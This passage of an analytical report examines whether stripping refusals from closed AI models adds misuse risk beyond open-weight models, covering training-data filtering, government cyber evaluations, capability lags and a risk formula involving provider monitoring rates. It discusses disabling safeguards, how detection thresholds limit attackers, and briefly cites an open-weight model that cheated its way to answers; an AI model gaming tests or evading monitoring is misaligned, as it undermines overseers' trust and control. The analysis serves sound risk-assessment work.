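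The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. They gave the rival open-weight models no extra training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. Their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They also thought the model might improve further if it were trained on the biology texts that OpenAI had left out of its original training.

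The study is reassuring about hosted fine-tuning, but only for one model at one time. OpenAI's researchers, who had far more control than any customer has, could not add much dangerous skill to gpt-oss. They attribute the small gains partly to the extensive training the model had already received, so a specialist might be able to add more to a different model. The cybersecurity scores are also badly out of date, because by October 2026 an open-weight model could write working attacks on most of the real software flaws in its developer's test.

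### Taking the knowledge out

Refusals are easy to undo because the model still contains the dangerous knowledge. A developer can instead try to keep that knowledge out of the model by removing the relevant material from its training data.

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. A program first searched the training documents for terms linked to biological threats. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every document with at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a less strict version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the final stage and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

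The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense, but no better than chance on the harder version of the biology test. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. This largely failed for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas several hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo earlier protections. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid another method that the researchers had applied after training.

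A filtered model can still use information it is given. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. None of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The researchers note that the model's help may be limited if the information is easy to find with a search tool, because a person could then look it up without the model.

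These were small models, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the standard biology test. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology left in its training data. The amount of filtering also seems to matter. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but did not cut the biology data in this way for o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. After OpenAI's researchers removed refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini. Perhaps half the documents were enough to teach most of the same facts.

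The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) summarises the company's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced this to security material in two later stages of training and removed that material before release, while keeping general coding tasks.

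Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version solved 81%, so it failed twice as many. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

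The cut put Kimi K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which by Moonshot's count scored 85.7% on the same test. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about five points lower than that, but would have scored about five points higher with the security material. Moonshot said it did not want an open-weight release to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that the model remained behind the best closed ones. The 81% score is for the model as released, though, and someone with suitable data could try to train the missing skill back in.

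Filtering training data seems to work better for knowledge about pathogens than for hacking skill. Facts about pathogens are concentrated in documents that a program can identify and remove. But the ability to exploit software overlaps heavily with the ability to write and debug it, which is one of the main things customers want from a model. Moonshot could not have filtered out much more of the hacking skill without risking the coding skill.

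Providers of closed models can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model has less of it to reveal if a customer removes the refusals. But vaccine researchers and other legitimate users then lose that knowledge too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and give the model access only when it is working for trusted users. Other customers could fine-tune the model, but it would lack the sensitive knowledge and have no access to the database.

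### Why the claim doesn't settle the risk

Removing refusals gives a model no new knowledge, but it does make the model more capable in the sense that matters to people who want to misuse it, which is what they can get it to do. Even though the model already had the knowledge, someone who could get no help from it before can now get full answers.

Whether this person could have got the same answers from an open-weight model is a separate question. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best open-weight model and one closed model both have an accuracy of 0.60, another closed model has an accuracy of 0.85, and all three comply 95% of the time once their refusals are removed.

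Removing refusals teaches neither closed model anything new, so we can't use this to tell which of them adds risk. The weaker one only matches the open-weight model's effective dangerous capability of 0.57, while the stronger one reaches 0.81.

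## How far behind closed models are open-weight models in cyber and biology?

Researchers usually measure how far the capabilities of open-weight models lag behind those of closed models in months. For hacking, most recent estimates are between four and seven months. These estimates don't apply to biology, and they describe the lag behind the strongest closed models, most of which customers can't fine-tune.

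### How researchers measure a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index, in which Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, puts old and new models on one scale.

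For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had come out, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The same data can therefore give a lag of two months or three, depending on whether we count to the release or to 3 December.

Raschka also gives the lag at release for several earlier models: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. On this index, open-weight models have not been steadily catching up. The method counts only closed models that the public could use, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

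A lag in months doesn't show how much better the closed model is. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from an organisation that campaigns for open models, shows how to convert one into the other. It uses data from METR, an evaluator that estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla put the open-weight lag at about 4.4 months and found that the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. The best closed model could therefore handle tasks longer by a factor of

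2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

The same lag in months means a larger gap in capability when AI improves faster. If closed models doubled their task length every three months instead, a 4.4-month lag would mean they could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long as open-weight models could.

On Raschka's method, the lag also doesn't grow when closed models jump ahead. In late October, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the general index of Epoch AI, a research group (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November, its successor, Fable 5.2, had scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That eight-point rise is as large as the average gap between open and closed models that Mozilla quotes from the same index. Yet the release of Fable 5.2 didn't change Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag, because the method measures the lag from when a closed model first reached Kimi's level. It doesn't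 show how long open-weight models will take to reach Fable 5.2's level.

### The UK government's July 2026 study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023, and in July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

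The first part used 70 tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites or breaking cryptography. AISI graded the tasks by how much experience a person would typically need to solve them. Eighteen were for technical people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years' experience and eight for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task.

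GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. Their results were similar at all four levels of difficulty, including the hardest. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

The second part used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold in the network and works alone.

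GLM-5.2 did worse here than on the narrow tasks. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

AISI combined the two parts to estimate a gap of four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had given an estimate of six to ten months. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks and because a model can stall for different reasons. GLM-5.2, for example, may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

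The ranges in this study were also easier than a well-defended network, because they had no active defenders and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. On the other hand, AISI didn't tune its setup for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

AISI also compared costs at the developers' advertised prices:

| What the model did | Closed model | Open-weight model |
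|---|---|---|
| One full-length attempt at a range | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) or $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| A narrow task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| A narrow task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

For the price of one range attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could pay for about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though real costs may differ because AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies. An attacker therefore has no financial reason to remove refusals from a closed model for tasks that both kinds of model can do. But the extra attempts don't help if the open-weight model always gets stuck at the same step.

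The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested GLM-5.2 separately in the same month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, but that across all subjects it was level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind closed models in cyber and six months behind overall.

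### Stronger open-weight models since July

The UK and US governments jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its planned open-weight release in late July. They found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it in six and seven.

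The difference was larger on ExploitBench, a test built by Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how powerful an attack the model can build from each. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

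The most serious outcome in this test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none. A model that is only a few months behind can therefore fail every time at a task that the best closed models complete about half the time. An attacker who needed this ability in July would have gained a lot from a closed model without refusals.

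Two months later, open-weight models had improved again. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which CAISI judged the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier and offered only to trusted defenders. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks on software by itself, and that its safeguards were easy to get past, unlike those on the Claude models they tested in the same way.

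Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Anthropic benefits if customers and governments see open-weight rivals as dangerous and its own safeguards as the standard to meet. GLM-5.3 could also have strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview without matching it.

Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 was a real advance. The security company Irregular gave it 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and it completed three of them at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test at Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes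 that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges. It tested both models on three ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, four to five months before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI concluded that open-weight models' lag had broadly held since July, while the hacking ability of models that anyone can download had risen.

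One of the new ranges, Doing Life, is a small company network whose machines are all up to date and running antivirus software. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few attempts, a difference of one could easily be chance, and either model might be somewhat better. Neither finished the hardest range, so success rates there don't show which is better. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, puts the cost of a successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro at about $42.

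This test is unusually relevant to closed models with their refusals removed because AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing. On these ranges, an attacker with an unrestricted Mythos 5 would have had no clear advantage over one who had downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro. An attacker with a newer closed model might have had one, since AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model.

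### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI estimates a longer lag in hacking than AISI does. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares models on an index built from several cyber tests and finds that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI published this estimate by 23 October, before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

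| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | All subjects | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | Several | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
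| AISI, December | Simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4–5 months |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Some of these differences are real. A model can be closer to the frontier in one skill than in another, and the lag changes whenever a new open-weight model comes out. But some come from the tests themselves, as CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and three closed models show (all in per cent):

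| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

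GLM-5.2 was far behind on the harder tests. The mathematics scores don't show this gap because all the models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI describes the same problem in early comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum. Newer tests then showed a large difference in their ability to build attacks. An index that includes many easy tests will tend to understate the lag.

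CAISI reduces this problem with item response theory, a statistical method also used for school exams. The method uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a lead of *d* points multiplies them by 10^(*d*/400). If one model solves a task half the time (odds of one to one), a model 100 points ahead would solve it about 64% of the time, and a model 400 points ahead about 91%.

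This method still depends on having enough tasks. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 had to estimate its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which left a wider margin of error than for other models. The same assessment gave GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report gave it 21.4%, so a difference of two or three points between models means little.

A model can also score well because it has seen the answers. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own software test, which models couldn't have seen in training, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code, the model drew on its memory of the original code in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Some of these scores therefore overstate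 how well a model would find flaws in code it had never seen. Closed models also draw on memory, so it is unclear whether this makes the lag look shorter or longer.

When CAISI measured the closed models' capabilities, it turned off their external safeguards but left their trained refusals in place. It didn't test any model with its refusals removed. If a closed model refused some of the tasks, its score would understate what it could do without refusals, and the true lag of open-weight models would be a little longer.

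### Biology and chemistry

The lag measured in hacking may not hold for biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. The lags could differ because developers can train a model to hack by letting it attack practice programs and automatically checking whether it succeeded, but nobody can check a laboratory procedure that way. Developers can also limit a model's biology knowledge by filtering its training data, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, without reducing its coding skills. An open-weight model might therefore be four months behind in hacking but much further behind, or less far behind, in biology.

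CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 contains some evidence about scientific knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, within about four points of all three closed models. On FrontierScience's olympiad problems in the same subjects, it scored 74.5%, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.5, 79.5% for Opus 4.8 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so only the difference from Mythos Preview is large enough to be meaningful.

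By these scores, the best open-weight model in June was close to closed models in academic science. But the scores combine three subjects, so a model could score well overall and still be weak in one. The questions also have short, known answers, so they don't test the practical problem-solving that an attacker would need.

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions. It answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. In the terms of Dombrowski and colleagues' formula, it measured compliance but not accuracy.

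OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss measured accuracy in biology, but the models tested are now more than a year old, so we can't use the results to determine how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in December 2026.

A tester could measure the gap by giving the newest open-weight and closed models the same practical questions in biology and chemistry, with refusals removed from both, and having experts mark the answers. To measure uplift, researchers would also need to study people. They could randomly assign novices to three groups and give them all the same harmless laboratory task. One group would have only a search engine, the second would have a search engine and the best open-weight model, and the third would have a search engine and the closed model. The marginal risk depends on how much better the third group does than the second.

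### The answer depends on the closed model

All the lags in the table above are between open-weight models and the closed frontier. But customers can mostly fine-tune only much older or smaller closed models, and open-weight models can be more capable than those.

Amazon's Ergo scores 323 on the Progress Index. No publicly available closed model reached that score until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, must both score below 323.

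| Model | Who can get it | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI's existing fine-tuning customers can fine-tune it | Below 323 |
| GPT-5 | Customers approved by Microsoft can fine-tune it | Below 323 |
| Ergo | Anyone can download it | 323 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone can download it | 337 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic's customers can use it | 368 |

Someone who removes the refusals from GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 gets a model that is weaker, both in general ability and at hacking, than open-weight models they could have downloaded. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 was as good at hacking as the most capable closed models from that February, which came out six months after GPT-5 and ten months after GPT-4.1. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have since surpassed GLM-5.2.

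For these models, the claim that removing refusals adds little risk is well supported, at least in hacking. The same claim about biology would require separate evidence.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google opened to fine-tuning in November, is harder to compare with the best open-weight models. It is too new for us to infer from its release date that it is weaker, so someone would have to compare their scores directly. Claude is even harder to compare, because it is unclear which versions enterprise customers can fine-tune through Amazon.

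Open-weight models are much further behind the most capable closed models. Claude Fable 5.2 is 31 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to trusted defenders, scored 57.2% on ExploitBench when the best open-weight model scored 21.4%. If somebody had removed its refusals and got past its external safeguards in the spring of 2026, they would have had a better hacking tool than any they could download. Open-weight models would have taken about five months to offer strong abilities of the same kind. The lead of a model that no outsider can use yet is harder to estimate, because these lags are measured from the day a closed model becomes available to outsiders.

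People who worry about removing refusals are right about models like these. Their argument would apply to hosted fine-tuning if a provider offered it for a frontier model on the day of release. The added risk would be greatest at release and would fall as open-weight models caught up, which would take two to seven months at the recent pace. A provider could avoid most of this risk by waiting to offer fine-tuning until an open-weight model matched the closed one. It would have to compare the models separately in each dangerous subject, since an open-weight model that has caught up in hacking may still be behind in biology.

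## How can the added risk be calculated?

A closed model's lead over open-weight models adds risk only if attackers can use that lead. That depends on what other tools they have and how often the provider stops them. The formula below combines these factors. It is a simplified illustration with example numbers, not a published method.

### A single attempt

Three probabilities describe one attempt at a harmful task:

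- *a* is the chance of success with the best tool the attacker already has, such as an open-weight model without refusals.
- *c* is the chance of success with a stripped closed model if nobody intervenes.
- *d* is the chance that the provider stops an attempt that uses the closed model.

For the closed model to help, the provider has to miss the attempt and the attempt then has to work, which happens with probability (1 − *d*)*c*. The stripped model therefore adds

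added success = max(0, (1 − *d*)*c* − *a*)

The result can't fall below zero, because an attacker who would do worse with the closed model can use the other tool instead.

| Case | *a* | *c* | *d* | (1 − *d*)*c* | Added success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attacker, old model open to fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Skilled attacker, frontier model | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
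| Skilled attacker, frontier model, better monitoring | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Novice, old model open to fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

In the first case, the attacker already has something much better than the old closed model. This is probably true of GPT-4.1 for hacking. In the second case, the closed model is so much better that it is worth using even though the provider stops one attempt in five.

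Better monitoring removes that advantage in the third case. The provider only has to stop enough attempts that using the closed model is no more likely to succeed than using a downloaded one. That happens once *d* reaches 1 − *a*/*c*, which is 40% for this model. If the closed model succeeded 90% of the time, the provider would have to stop two-thirds of attempts. A provider with a bigger lead over open-weight models therefore needs better monitoring.

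These results assume that attackers choose the model most likely to succeed. In the first case, someone who used the old model out of habit would succeed 8% of the time instead of 30%, so the stripped model would reduce harm. Records of real misuse provide some evidence of how attackers choose.

The formula also assumes that detection prevents the harm. But an attacker who loses an account may switch to an open-weight model and still succeed with probability *a*. The overall chance of success is then (1 − *d*)*c* + *da*, and subtracting *a* leaves

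added success = (1 − *d*)(*c* − *a*)

whenever *c* is larger than *a*. The second case now adds 0.16 instead of 0.10, and the third adds 0.10 instead of nothing. Monitoring that only closes accounts can shrink the added risk but can't eliminate it. For that, the provider would need to end the attempt altogether, for example by reporting the attacker to the police in time. If it finds the malware in its logs after the attacker has copied it, it hasn't stopped anything.

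Safeguards can also slow attackers down without stopping them. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, calculate yearly risk as

risk = *N* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *N* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from each success, *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*. With bans and filters, an attacker needs longer to reach the same chance of success. Somebody who would have needed ten weeks might need fifteen, and may give up after twelve.

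Clymer and colleagues then subtract the risk that would exist without the AI assistant. For a closed model with its refusals removed, the baseline would instead be the risk from people using the best open-weight model.

### How the attacker's skill changes the answer

The old closed model adds no risk from the skilled attacker, but it adds 0.03 from the novice, who can't run a large open-weight model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, although highly motivated attackers remain a concern.

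A novice may have better options than this case assumes, because hosting companies run large open-weight models for paying customers. If renting one raised the novice's chance from 0.05 to 0.08, the old closed model would again add nothing. The novice also has to get access to the stripped closed model. OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers and Microsoft vets applicants for GPT-5, so a novice might have to buy access from someone who already has an account.

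Well-resourced attackers may have better options than any open-weight model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that a state agency or organised criminal group might steal a model's weights, train its own model on a hosted model's answers, or buy access through intermediaries. Restricting a model delays only people who lack these options.

Commey puts this into a formula for the release of open weights. The capability that a release adds for a group, measured at a later date, is the model's usefulness to that group multiplied by the chance that the group would still have had no adequate substitute. If groups find substitutes at a constant average rate of *λ* per year, this comes to

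added capability = *q* × e^(−*λt*)

where *q* is the model's usefulness and *t* is the time in years. Commey's example uses a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who would find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who would need about 1.43 years. After one year, the release would still be adding 39% of the model's full usefulness for those attackers and 50% for defenders. For low-skill attackers with almost no route to a substitute, it would add nearly 100%.

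Those rates are assumptions, but the same reasoning applies to a closed model without refusals. It adds most for the people with the fewest alternatives, though they may also be the worst at using it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine cyberattacks by different kinds of attacker. AI raised the total risk in seven of the nine models, but it didn't consistently help less skilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. An analyst would therefore need separate values of *a* and *c* for each kind of attacker.

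### Adding up the attempts

Suppose skilled attackers make 20 attempts a month and open-weight models take four months to catch up with the frontier model in the second case, which is within the range of recent estimates for hacking. The stripped model then adds

20 attempts × 4 months × 0.10 = 8 successes

Attackers would have succeeded 24 times in those four months without the stripped model, and they succeed 32 times with it. Once an open-weight model also succeeds half the time, *a* rises to 0.50 and the stripped model adds no further successes. Attackers then succeed ten times a month, but they would do so even if nobody had stripped the closed model.

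The closed model's advantage can disappear well before open-weight models catch up. An open-weight model needs to reach only 0.40 to be as good a choice as the closed one, because nobody monitors it. If *a* rose steadily from 0.30 to 0.50 over the four months, the advantage would be gone after two months, and the closed model would have added only two successes. A short lead also matters less for slow projects, because an attacker who needs a year can switch to the open-weight model partway through.

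Looking only at the chance of success can understate the added risk, because the stripped model could also attract more attempts. If it attracted five extra attempts a month, attackers would succeed 10 times a month, compared with 6 without the model. It would then add four successes a month instead of two. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* includes AI's effect on all four factors in its calculations: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack.

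The total of eight also covers only one closed model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why a gap can persist even though every capability spreads. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model to a given standard. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

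This has two effects. More developers can afford to reach the old standard, which raises *a* in the formula. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. But the biggest spenders also get a better model for the same money, which raises *c* for the newest models. They call this the performance effect.

If a provider opened every new frontier model to fine-tuning on release, and each had the same 0.10 advantage, attackers would gain two extra successes a month indefinitely, or 24 a year. The gap would close if the best models already did a task about as well as anyone could use, because weaker developers' models would then catch up.

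How long open-weight models take to catch up is also uncertain. AISI cautioned that its July estimate of how far they lag in hacking did not predict whether they would match the most recent jumps in ability. A window that a provider expected to last four months could last much longer.

### When a delay prevents harm

A provider could refuse to offer fine-tuning for its frontier model until open-weight models had caught up. This would prevent harm from a ransomware gang that attacks every month with whatever tools it has, because the gang would succeed less often during the four-month wait and couldn't make up the missed successes later.

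Somebody planning a single attack might wait for the open-weight model. The closed model with its refusals removed would give them a 40% chance of success today, while the open-weight model would give them a 50% chance in four months, with no provider monitoring its use. Waiting would postpone the attack without preventing it, and would make it slightly more likely to succeed.

The delay could still prevent harm if defenders used the time. If they halved the chance of success with the open-weight model before its release, the attacker who waited would have a 25% chance instead of the 40% available at the start.

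In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when the first models gain a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For example, they could help power and water companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic.

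Toner argues that restrictions can't keep a given AI ability from attackers indefinitely. An ability that first requires a world-class computing cluster may run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later, so controls would have to become steadily more invasive to contain it. But Toner supports limited measures that delay the spread of dangerous abilities, including the current practice of keeping frontier models private. Keeping the newest models out of general fine-tuning services fits this approach. Better forecasting can also give defenders more time by letting them start earlier.

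*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise points out that controlling the spread of AI becomes harder as more companies develop advanced models, and that these controls block useful applications along with harmful ones.

How much a buffer helps depends on how quickly defenders can act. Commey considers a policy of giving selected defenders a model first and releasing it publicly later. This gives them an exclusive head start only if they deploy their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Under Commey's assumptions, the chance of this is

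*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *μ* is the yearly rate at which defenders finish deploying, *λ* is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and *τ* is the time until public release. With a release after four months and Commey's rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, defenders who need six months on average have a 42% chance of finishing in time. Defenders who need one month have a 91% chance.

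### How defenders have used a real head start

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Claude models have since found flaws much faster than people have fixed them. By 2 November, Anthropic had told open-source projects about 5,087 flaws found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and it knew that developers had fixed 629 of them, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

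Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted fewer fixes, 217 after seven months. Users may not have installed the fixes that developers have released.

People can't review and fix possible flaws as fast as they are being found. In November, Anthropic had 37,966 possible flaws on its list, but outside security companies had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* reports that several maintainers, the people who look after software projects, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. It also reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited had risen from 32 days to 43.

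This is discouraging because GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with some of Mythos Preview's strengths, came out about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But the share of flaws fixed doesn't measure how much harder attacks have become, because some flaws are far more useful to attackers than others, and Anthropic tries to report the most serious ones first.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare an unused buffer to China's zero-Covid policy. Strict controls kept the virus out for two years, but many elderly people remained unvaccinated and the available vaccines were weaker than some foreign ones. Many people died after the controls ended. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to help hospitals, utilities and ports use access to AI to build working defences, because many lack the staff to do it alone.

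Restrictions also have drawbacks that the formula leaves out. Ee and Kraprayoon note that restrictions delay useful products and make developers' claims harder for outsiders to check. They can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in in July 2026, the safeguards on closed models blocked its requests for forensic analysis. Aspen Digital reports that the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. A full comparison would subtract any harm that defenders could prevent with less restricted models.

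A head start may be worth less in biology than in hacking. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Toner acknowledges that a buffer could be too short, either because AI advances very quickly or because somebody discovers a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking.

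### Rare catastrophes

For most crimes, an added success rate of 0.001 would hardly matter. But the harm also depends on the damage each success causes:

added harm = attempts × added success × damage per success

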